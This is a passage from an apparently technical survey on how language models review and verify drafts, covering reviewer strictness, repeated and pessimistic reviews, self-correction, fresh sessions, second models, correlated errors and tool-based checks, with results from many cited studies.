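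Newer models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's result. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Reasoning Jury*, where GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt. With a longer prompt that also asked for evidence and severity, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 83.1 with the original prompt, so the change of prompt may explain some of the lower scores. When Opus 4.6 flagged a step as wrong, it was right 81.7% of the time, but it caught only 62.5% of the wrong steps.

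### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Hard2Verify scores reviewers on which steps they flag, not on their explanations. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the explanations too. Experts analysed 888 model-written proofs of undergraduate and doctoral problems, chosen partly because repeated automatic reviews disagreed about them. A separate model then compared each reviewer's reasons with the experts' analysis. This model agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time.

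| Reviewer | Correct proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

The average catch rate across the models tested fell by 12.3 percentage points when a catch counted only if the model's reasons for it were sound. The models differed greatly in strictness. Opus 4.8 rarely rejected a correct proof but passed most of the flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 caught about twice as many flawed proofs and rejected about six times as many correct ones.

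The experts read every proof to the end. Models often make small, easily repaired slips before the mistake that ruins the argument, and a reader who stops at the first slip can miss the serious one. A reviewer with the complete draft can also see whether the later argument depends on the slip.

Sound reasons also help a generator correct itself. Wang and colleagues had Nemotron-3-super answer 30 competition problems 64 times each, and 80.0% of the 1,920 answers were right. A panel of reviewers flagged faults in the reasoning behind 372 of the 384 wrong answers and 505 of the 1,536 right ones. Nemotron then retried the flagged problems with the reviewers' feedback.

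| Feedback | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the faults only | 146 of 372 | 27 of 505 | 86.2% |
| Location, explanation and severity | 181 of 372 | 18 of 505 | 88.5% |

The panel flagged a third of the right answers, but the second attempts rarely made them wrong. Some of those flags may have been justified, since faulty reasoning can lead to a right answer. By the accuracy formula for one review and one revision, the break-even base rate is about 98% with explanations and 96% without. The experiment only compared two kinds of feedback, so it does not show how many wrong answers a second attempt without feedback would have corrected.

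### Rejecting correct work

Stricter instructions can make a reviewer reject good answers without making it much better at finding bad ones. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with one correct program and one buggy one. The models had to judge each program from the written requirement alone, without running it. Jin and Chen used three prompts, which requested a yes-or-no verdict alone, a verdict with an explanation, or a verdict with an explanation and a fix.

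With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26.2% of the correct programs on HumanEval, a standard set of Python tasks. This rose to 58.5% when the prompt asked for an explanation and to 73.2% when it also asked for a fix. On MBPP, a larger set of short Python tasks, the rates were 35.9%, 74.1% and 87.9%. The longer prompts could catch few additional bugs, because GPT-4o accepted few buggy programs even with the shortest prompt. On MBPP, asking for an explanation and a fix reduced the number of buggy programs it accepted from 19 to almost none, but increased the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451.

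The prompts had weaker or different effects on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly rejected 58.5% of the correct MBPP programs with the shortest prompt and 62.3% with the longest. Asking Mistral Small 3.1 for an explanation lowered its false rejections on HumanEval from 35.9% to 31.1%, but more than doubled the share of buggy programs it accepted. Most of these models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current reviewers.

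The wording of the longest prompt may partly explain its effect. The model had to give its verdict before its explanation, so the explanation could not inform the verdict. It had to give an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was no, which may have suggested that a fault was likely. Putting the analysis before the verdict might have had a different effect.

Jin and Chen classified the reasons that the models gave for 4,190 wrong rejections. In almost half (48.2%), the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without giving an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1% it relied on a requirement that the task did not contain, in 13.2% it claimed a mistake at a boundary, such as using "less than" where "at most" was needed, and in 11.7% it misread the requirement. Few of the rejections were about style or speed. A system can screen out many wrong rejections by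 requiring the model to supply a failing input and then running the program on it.

Strict prompts can also make models reject correct proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared three grading prompts on competition proofs, and the one that demanded a strict step-by-step evaluation led to many more of these rejections. That prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones, by 27.3%. Naik and colleagues suggest that a reviewer working step by step may miss parts of the wider argument that resolve an apparent gap.

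Smaller models had the opposite weakness and accepted more flawed proofs than the leading models did. Sometimes they repeated the faulty reasoning, and sometimes they supplied a missing argument themselves and accepted the proof as if the argument had been there. Under one prompt, which made use of this habit, the reviewer had to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

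### Adjusting strictness inside the model

Prompts are a crude way to control a reviewer's strictness because they also change other parts of its behaviour. In *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead changed strictness by editing the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent the text inside the model as it writes. They studied Qwen3-8B, a small open model that writes one paragraph for each step of the solution it reviews.

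The researchers collected cases in which the model sometimes caught an error and sometimes missed the same one. They recorded the hidden state at the blank line just before the relevant paragraph and calculated

d = average state before a correct rejection − average state before a false acceptance

Adding a multiple of the direction d at every paragraph break made the reviewer stricter. At the most effective setting, it passed 33.3% fewer flawed solutions as fully correct. A second direction, calculated from correct solutions, made the reviewer more lenient and reduced its rejections of correct solutions by 56.5%. Each adjustment tended to make the other kind of error more common.

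The edits changed the content of the reviews as well as the verdicts. In one solution, a step simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44. The unedited reviewer repeated the faulty arithmetic and accepted the step, but the stricter version recalculated and found x + 59. The model seems to start leaning towards accepting or rejecting a step, at least in part, before it writes its reasons, since a change made before the paragraph could alter its conclusion. This would help explain why some explanations merely defend a verdict.

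Zhou and colleagues then adjusted strictness separately for each solution. A small classifier uses the model's hidden states to estimate whether the solution is correct. The system makes the reviewer stricter if the solution looks wrong and more lenient if it looks right. They applied this to FARE-20B, a model already trained as a reviewer, on Hard2Verify's task of finding the first error. It correctly located the first error in 37.3% of flawed solutions, up from 28.5%, and accepted 81.0% of correct solutions, up from 76.2%. A uniform change in strictness would be unlikely to improve both rates. The method requires access to the model's internal states, which users of closed models do not have.

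### Rejecting a draft if any review finds a fault

A simpler way to make a reviewer stricter is to run it several times and reject the draft if any of the reviews reports a fault. Researchers call this pessimistic verification. If each review independently has catch rate r and false alarm rate f, then k reviews have

catch rate = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

false alarm rate = 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

Every added review raises both the share of flawed proofs caught and the share of correct proofs wrongly flagged. The table shows the effect for a lenient reviewer with rates of 40% and 3%, respectively.

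| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 40% | 3% |
| Majority of three | 35% | 0.3% |
| Any of three | 78% | 9% |
| Any of eight | 98% | 22% |

A majority vote makes this reviewer worse at catching errors, since most of its reviews miss any given flaw. Under the pessimistic rule, one review that identifies the flaw is enough. False alarms accumulate in the same way, so the rule works best when they are rare. DeepSeekMath-V2 is an extreme case because it requires a proof to pass 64 reviews. If each review had a 1% chance of wrongly flagging a correct proof, the proof would pass all 64 only about 53% of the time. Like QED, DeepSeek's system can tolerate losing some correct proofs because it keeps writing new ones.

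Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, tested a method that reviews the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 1,000 graded olympiad solutions, GPT-5-mini caught about 66% of flawed solutions with one review and 82% with up to seven checks. The share of correct solutions it wrongly flagged rose from 8% to 15%.

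Some of those false alarms pointed to real errors that the human graders had missed. Huang and colleagues examined samples of proofs that the graders had passed but the reviewers had rejected. Gemini 3 Pro had found a critical error in 8 of 10 proofs. GPT-5 had found one in 9 of 20, and another 9 of those 20 had only minor faults. For the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 rejections were baseless. Measured false alarm rates can therefore make strong reviewers look worse than they are.

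The same method helped Gemini 3 Pro write better proofs. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a direct attempt earned 13 of 42 points. Revising until the proof passed 12 ordinary reviews raised the score to 17. The version with progressively closer checks raised it to 22 and used about 25% less computation than the 12 reviews, though still more than seven times as much as the direct attempt.

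Wang and colleagues found a similar contrast between voting and pooling when several reviewers marked faulty steps in Hard2Verify. Majority votes caught only 38% to 63% of the wrong steps because reviewers often disagreed about where an error lay. Pooling, which keeps every reviewer's findings, gave most of the benefit of using several reviewers. Having the reviewers discuss their findings did better than pooling in four of six panels and worse in the other two. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B that discussed their findings scored 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. Reviewing all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, while a single review of each by Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7.

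Repeated reviews help less than the formulas predict when the model misses the same error each time, because the formulas assume that the reviews are independent. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, used GPT-5.5 to review 16 research-level proofs in which referees had identified 24 errors. One ordinary review caught 54% of the errors, and repeating the review caught hardly any more. The researchers then had the model rewrite each proof as short sections, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and check the sections one at a time. One review of the sections caught 66% of the errors, and repeated reviews raised that to 71%.

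Full research papers were harder to review. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. With GPT-5.4 mini, eight reviews by either method missed about 40% of these errors. The reviews also reported several other faults per paper, some of which may have been real errors that nobody had noticed.

Reviews that use different prompts are less likely to miss the same errors. Naik and colleagues used an AI coding agent to develop 12 prompts, each telling the reviewer to examine proofs in a different way. Using all of them, gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single prompt. Rejecting a proof whenever any of these prompts objected would have rejected too many correct ones, so the researchers built another set of prompts for everyday use. With this set, a proof is reviewed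 12 times and accepted if at least eight reviews accept it. On one collection of proofs, this raised the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B, a small open model, from 75.5% to 85.2%. It also raised the share of proofs on which three repeated runs gave the same verdict from 76.8% to 92.0%.

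## Self-review, fresh sessions and second models

Repeated reviews add little when they all miss the same errors. A model reviewing its own draft may keep missing the same mistakes, because whatever led it to make them can also lead it to accept them. Developers can make the review more independent by running it in a fresh session, where the model does not see how the draft was produced, or by using a different model. Either way, the reviewer has only the question and the draft to work from unless it can also open files or run code.

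### Asking a model to check its own answer

Researchers call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its answer without new evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), using three prompts in one conversation. The prompts asked the model to answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. The table shows accuracy on school word problems and multiple-choice common-sense questions. For the last column, the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right.

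| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopped by the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, word problems | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, word problems | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Earlier studies reported that self-correction improved accuracy on the same tests, but they used the answer key in this way. With the key, a review can never spoil a correct answer, and on a multiple-choice question, learning that an answer is wrong also rules out one option. Without the key, accuracy fell in every row. The drops for GPT-4 are less certain than those for GPT-3.5 because they come from samples of 200 questions.

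GPT-3.5 did especially badly on the common-sense questions. The wrong options in those questions often look somewhat relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking for a review pushed the model towards choosing a different option.

Some reported gains came from fuller instructions in the feedback prompt. In one earlier study, models wrote text under a set of constraints, and the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. With those prompts, self-correction raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

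They also tested a debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's solutions to word problems and revised their own. With six responses in total, the debate got 83.2% of the problems right, while a majority vote among six separate attempts got 85.3%. With nine responses, the figures were 83.0% and 88.2%. The extra computation therefore helped more when the attempts stayed independent.

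A request to check an answer can also sound like a hint that the answer is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions from seven classification tasks and then challenged each answer, right or wrong. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points on average. The question "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 22.9. GPT-4 was steadier than most, with a drop of 6.4 points.

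The models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so the changes were not random. But most of their first answers were right, and when they changed a wrong answer, the new one could also be wrong.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Self-correction can fail because the model does not find its mistake or cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues measured these two abilities separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023). They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically or tracking objects as people swap them. For each solution, human annotators or a program marked the first logical mistake. In one solution, the model dropped the word "hypochlorite" from a list it was sorting.

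GPT-4, the best of five models, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 52.9% of cases. Annotators without special expertise almost always agreed about where the mistakes were, so the puzzles were not ambiguous. When Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it continue from there, accuracy rose on all five kinds of puzzle, and few correct answers changed. In the earlier accuracy formula, the catch rate r was a bigger obstacle than the repair rate s.

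Pointing a model to an error helps only if the location is correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) had three models locate their own errors and then use those locations to correct them. This lowered GPT-3.5's correction rate from 26.8% to 15.5% and a Claude model's from 29.1% to 12.8%. Either the locations were inaccurate, or naming one made the model more likely to keep its faulty reasoning.

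The Claude model recognised only 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1% of them when it tried again, so many of the corrections cannot have come from finding the error. A second attempt can succeed because the model solves the problem from scratch and happens to use a better approach.

The strongest of the three, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected the smallest share of its errors, 16.7%, although that figure is based on few errors.

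Models sometimes recognise a mistake when it is presented outside the conversation in which they made it. In a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 answered that 9,677 was not prime because 13 × 745 = 9,677, but the product is 9,685. In a separate session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9,677.

This is weaker evidence for a fresh review than it first appears. The new session removed the pressure to defend the answer, but the narrow question also directed the model to the claim, which a reviewer given the whole draft would have to find.

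### The same error in the model's text and the user's

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested models on two versions of a conversation that differed only in where an error appeared. In one, the error was at the end of the model's own unfinished reply, which the model then continued. In the other, the same text was in the user's message, and the model wrote a new reply. If a model corrects the error only in the second version, it must have had the information needed to correct it in the first.

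The blind spot is the share of this ability that disappears when the error is in the model's own text:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text) / (accuracy with the error in the user's text)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own text instead of the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user makes the error, but 28% of the time when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models that do not write a reasoning trace was 64.5%. The errors ranged from simple ones, such as giving 1 + 1 as 3, to real mistakes in solutions to hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4, a more capable closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

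Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so what the models had lacked was mostly a prompt to reconsider. With its reasoning trace switched off, Qwen3-14B recovered from 11.7% of the planted errors without the word and 86.8% with it. With reasoning switched on, it recovered from 84.3%.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common datasets for training assistants, the typical example contains no words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In two datasets written by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training the small model Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. Models that write a reasoning trace had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning that they corrected their own text more often than the user's.

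The 64.5% does not measure how often self-review fails in practice, because nobody asked the model to review its own text and the errors were planted. A second pass in the same conversation includes a request to review, which may have some of the same effect as "Wait". When Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected, and placed them in the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Moving a draft to a new position helps with errors that the model can already recognise, but the models apparently could not recognise most of the natural errors in these tests.

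### What newer models gain from revising

Results for more recent models are better than those from 2023, but they vary greatly with the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their own answers without outside help. One task was to assign "true" or "false" to the variables of a logical formula so that every part of it holds. Such an assignment can be hard to find but is easy to check by substituting the values. The table compares this task with multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning.

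| Model | Formulas, before and after revision | Expert questions, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 for formulas, 2.5 for expert questions) | 97.0% → 100% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

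On the formulas, revision turned at most 2.1% of a model's answers from right to wrong. On the expert questions, the gains were small even though revision changed many answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 10.6% of its answers but turned 9.3% from right to wrong. On a set of multiple-choice reasoning problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. In that benchmark, revision helped more on the kinds of problem that two other models rated as easy to verify.

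Gemini Pro's gains were small throughout. Its first answers were often right, and it may already have corrected some errors in its reasoning trace, leaving fewer to fix in revision.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 29 open models, also found losses. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no questions about a passage, for 10 of 28 on school word problems, and for 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. The study reports the share of correct answers that revision spoils (f·b in the earlier formula) and the share of wrong answers that it corrects (r·s), which together give a break-even base rate for each model.

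| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers corrected | Break-even base rate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | 17.4% | 19.1% | 35.0% | 65% | +25.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, word problems | 79.5% | 4.2% | 48.1% | 92% | +6.5 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, passage questions | 85.8% | 1.4% | 20.7% | 94% | +1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, passage questions | 89.3% | 5.4% | 35.0% | 87% | −1.1 |

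Llama-3.1-8B gained the most accuracy even though it changed almost a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones, because it had so few right answers to begin with. Llama-3.1-70B corrected wrong answers just as often and spoiled right ones much less often, but its initial accuracy was above its break-even point, so it lost accuracy.

A system can also decide for each answer whether to revise it. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% when the model always revised, and 86.0% when the classifier decided. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on the causal questions, always revising would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but accuracy stayed at 56.1% when the classifier decided. These results are exploratory because the surviving records do not always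 show that the classifiers were tested on new examples.

Neither study compared a revision with a second attempt made without the first answer, so the gains could come from checking the draft or from solving the problem again.

### A fresh session and a second model

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers with different degrees of independence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 texts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors, 150 in all. Claude then reviewed the texts in the original session or in a new one, and three models from other developers reviewed them too. Song tested ten arrangements in 900 review sessions.

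The main score, F1, uses the same formula as the balanced F1 in Hard2Verify, but with precision in place of the share of correct steps accepted. Song calculated F1 for each review and averaged the results. All the new-session reviewers in the table received the same prompt and saw only the text.

| Reviewer | Precision | Catch rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, same session | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
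| Claude, second review in the same session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Claude, fresh session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

A fresh session alone brought no significant gain. Its reviews were somewhat more precise but caught no more errors. Among these reviewers, only the second review in the same session differed significantly from the fresh session, and it was worse. GPT-5.4 had the highest score, but its lead over Claude in a fresh session could be due to chance. The lightweight Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude on its own work, so using another developer's model was not enough to make a review useful.

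The models differed more in which errors they found. In the first run, Claude in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. They had 35 in common, so together they found 85, or 56.7%. Two fresh reviews by Claude together found significantly fewer, 64 or 42.7%. If Claude and GPT-5.4 had found errors independently of each other, the pair would have found about 96. The two models therefore tended to miss the same errors, but less so than two reviews by the same model.

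The advantage may not have come from mixing models. Where the comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and one review by each model found 82. That difference was not significant. Much of the gain over two Claude reviews may have come from adding a reviewer that was better at this task. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a reviewer's capability from that of its independence, because every text came from Claude and each level of capability had only one outside model.

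The size of the gain is also uncertain. The first run was among the most favourable, and other combinations of runs gave 44.7% to 56.7% for mixed pairs and 30.0% to 42.7% for pairs of Claude reviews. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords. Because 20 of Claude's 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English, the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

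Song is the work's only author, and the records of Claude's sessions contain no raw model output. Song excluded one set of 30 sessions because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The other Claude records remain unverified. Reviewers in the same session also see the original request, so comparing them with reviewers in a fresh session changes two things at once.

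On code, Claude in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, against 29.8% for GPT-5.4 with the same prompt. On tutorials, GPT-5.4 did better, with 40.7% against 24.5% for Claude. There were only ten texts of each kind, but all the outside reviewers did better than Claude on the tutorials, so the pattern deserves further testing.

A second model can also add false alarms. By a rough keyword count, 9.4% of the outside reviewers' false alarms reflected gaps in their own knowledge. In most of these, the reviewer claimed that features or tools connected with the generator did not exist.

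### Shared mistakes and shared preferences

Different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, pairs that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

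This matters when a reviewer answers the question itself and flags any draft that differs. Suppose the reviewer also errs on half of the questions that the generator got wrong. It would miss about 17% of the generator's errors if their wrong answers matched only by chance, and 30% if they matched 60% of the time.

Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers in place of the answer key. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it rejected right answers to questions it had got wrong.

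Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. But accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A developer who pairs two leading models from different companies may therefore get a less independent review than expected. Using a weaker model as the reviewer wouldn't necessarily help, since it makes more errors of its own.

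The overlap extends beyond multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions, and a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once.

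Models may also favour their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports that a 2024 study found leading models could recognise their own outputs and preferred them, and that the preference was stronger when recognition was better. That would be a reason not to let a model judge its own draft against another model's.

Later work makes the evidence less clear. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that early measurements did not separate bias from answer quality. A strong model that always prefers its own answers to those of a much weaker one may be right. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) compared several generators and judges and found no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If models mainly share a preference for model-written text, using a different model as the reviewer will not remove it.

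### Whether the reviewer uses the draft

When a strong model reviews a weak model's draft, the result usually improves. The reviewer may have found and fixed the draft's errors, or it may have ignored the draft and solved the problem itself. Ning, Li and Yu (2026), in *Revision or Re-Solving?*, separated these explanations by measuring accuracy under four conditions:

- x₁: the generator answers the question.
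- x₂: the reviewer receives the question and the generator's draft, and writes an improved answer.
- x₃: the reviewer receives only the question and answers it directly.
- x₄: the reviewer receives the same prompt as in x₂, but with an empty draft that has the right format and no useful content.

For a multiple-choice question, the empty draft consists of two generic sentences and an arbitrary answer letter. For a programming problem, it is a valid piece of Python that does nothing. The total gain from the second pass then splits into three parts:

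x₂ − x₁ = (x₃ − x₁) + (x₄ − x₃) + (x₂ − x₄)

The first part is re-solving, which is how much better the reviewer is at answering the question on its own. The second is the scaffold effect, the benefit from the review prompt and the draft's format. The third is the content effect, the benefit or harm from what the generator wrote.

The table shows the results when GPT-4o-mini generated the answers and the stronger Gemini 3 Flash reviewed them. GPQA is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and LiveCodeBench contains 1,054 competitive programming problems.

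| | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's draft (x₁) | 33.3% | 28.5% |
| Reviewer with the draft (x₂) | 87.4% | 78.1% |
| Reviewer answering directly (x₃) | 89.9% | 43.1% |
| Reviewer with an empty draft (x₄) | 90.4% | 86.0% |
| Re-solving effect (points) | +56.6 | +14.6 |
| Scaffold effect (points) | +0.5 | +42.9 |
| Content effect (points) | −3.0 | −7.9 |

On GPQA, the second pass raised accuracy by 54 points, but the whole gain came from solving the questions again rather than from correcting the draft. The reviewer did slightly better when it never saw the draft, though the difference was not statistically significant. The same was true on Humanity's Last Exam, where the reviewer scored 37.5% with the draft and 41.7% without it.

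For questions like these, sending the problem straight to the stronger model gives the same accuracy without a draft. A reviewer that solves the problem again doesn't need to wait for the generator, so both can start at the same time and the system can compare their answers when they finish. Disagreement is a useful warning, although agreement is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes.

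On the coding problems, the stronger model solved 43.1% directly, 78.1% when it reviewed the weak draft, and 86.0% when it was given a blank template instead. The weak draft led to a correct program on 44 problems where the template did not, and to a failure on 127 where the template succeeded. The draft's content therefore did harm compared with a blank template, but reviewing the draft was still much better than using it unchanged or having the stronger model answer directly.

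Ning and colleagues attribute the harm to anchoring, in which the reviewer stays too close to the draft. A weak program contains many specific decisions about how to read the input and organise the code. In one case, the reviewer kept the draft's fragile way of reading input instead of writing a more reliable one. With another pair of models, the loss from the draft's content grew from 0.6 points on easy problems to 5.1 on hard ones. A multiple-choice draft contains few specific decisions, so a strong reviewer can discard it more easily.

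The benefit of the empty draft is harder to explain. Ning and colleagues suggest that a program-shaped template encourages the model to complete every part, including the code that handles input and output. Accuracy hardly changed when they removed the required function name from the template, so the name was not responsible. But the prompt with the empty draft also told the model to review the solution carefully and look for errors, which the direct prompt did not. They did not test those instructions without a template, so either the template or the instructions could be the cause.

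A good draft can help a weak reviewer. When the two models exchanged roles on GPQA, GPT-4o-mini scored 57.6% reviewing Gemini's drafts and 34.3% answering directly. But 89.9% of the drafts were correct, so the review lowered accuracy by 32 points. On the coding problems, the weaker reviewer raised accuracy from 43.7% to 51.6%, though it solved only 28.2% of them directly.

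## What calculators, code and proof checkers can settle

A model that reviews a draft by reading it can repeat a mistake made by the model that wrote it, or accept a false claim because it sounds plausible. Calculators, programs and proof checkers can replace part of that reading, and their results don't depend on how convincing the draft is. A person or a model still has to choose what to run and interpret the result.

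### The stages of an executable check

An executable check has five stages:

1. Pick a claim to test, which may be a single step or the final answer.
2. Translate it into an expression, a program or a formal statement.
3. Run it.
4. Read the output and compare it with the draft.
5. Accept, reject or revise the draft.

A tool is exact only in running the calculation it is given. In the tank problem, where the right answer is 37.5 minutes, a reviewer might translate the question into a calculation in any of these ways.

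| Program | Output | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 25 ÷ 8 | 37.5 | Accepts the right answer |
| 480 ÷ 8 | 60 | Accepts Draft B's wrong answer and rejects the right one |
| Start with 180 litres, add 8 each minute and count the minutes until the tank holds 480 | 38 | Rejects the right answer |

All three programs run without errors. The one that returns 60 is based on Draft B's misreading that the draining emptied the tank. The one that returns 38 is based on a correct reading of the problem but counts only whole minutes.

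Reading the output can also go wrong. A program that compares text would treat "37.5 minutes" and "37 minutes 30 seconds" as different answers. Comparing numbers directly also needs care, because computers usually store decimals in rounded form. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3 returns False. Checks therefore often require someone to choose a tolerance, the largest difference at which two numbers still count as equal.

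### Producing an answer and testing one

A program can calculate an answer from the question, or it can take a proposed answer and test whether it meets the question's conditions. For the tank, a test could start with 480 litres, subtract 12 × 25, add 8 litres for each proposed minute of refilling, and check whether the total is 480 again. An answer of 37.5 minutes gives 480, while Draft B's 60 minutes gives 660. The test exposes the misreading because it has to include the water left in the tank.

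Testing an answer with the program that produced it adds little. If the program calculated 480 ÷ 8, rerunning it returns 60 again. This can catch an error the model made in copying the output, but otherwise the rerun matches the answer whether the answer is right or wrong. In the earlier formula, accepting a draft multiplies the odds that it is right by (1−f)/(1−r). If a rerun never disagrees, its catch rate r and false alarm rate f are both zero, so the odds are multiplied by 1 and don't change.

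A newly written program is a better check, but it can be based on the same misreading of the question. Suppose 80% of answers are right, and 60% of the wrong ones come from coding slips and 40% from misreading the question. If the new program catches every slip, repeats every misreading and raises no false alarms, it multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by 2.5, which raises the probability from 80% to about 91%. If a test using a different method also caught half of the misreadings, the probability would be about 95%.

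Two methods from 2023 helped establish this kind of checking. In CRITIC, a model sent parts of its draft to tools such as a search engine or a Python interpreter, then used the results to revise the draft. This worked better than having the model criticise its draft without tools. Code-based self-verification prompted GPT-4 Code Interpreter, a version of GPT-4 that could run Python, to test its solutions with code and try again when a test failed. This improved accuracy on competition mathematics, although the same model wrote both the solution and the test.

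### Comparing an answer with a key

Even with an answer key, checking can require calculation, because the same quantity can be written in different ways. For example, 25 metres per second equals 90 kilometres per hour, and 1/√2 equals √2/2. Programs with fixed comparison rules often reject such matches, and language models can miscalculate when they compare answers.

In *CoSineVerifier*, Feng, An and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to compare answers with reference answers, using a Python interpreter and a unit converter. The model receives the question and both answers. If it needs a calculation, it writes a tool call, and the system runs the call in an isolated environment and returns the output. The model then judges whether the answers match.

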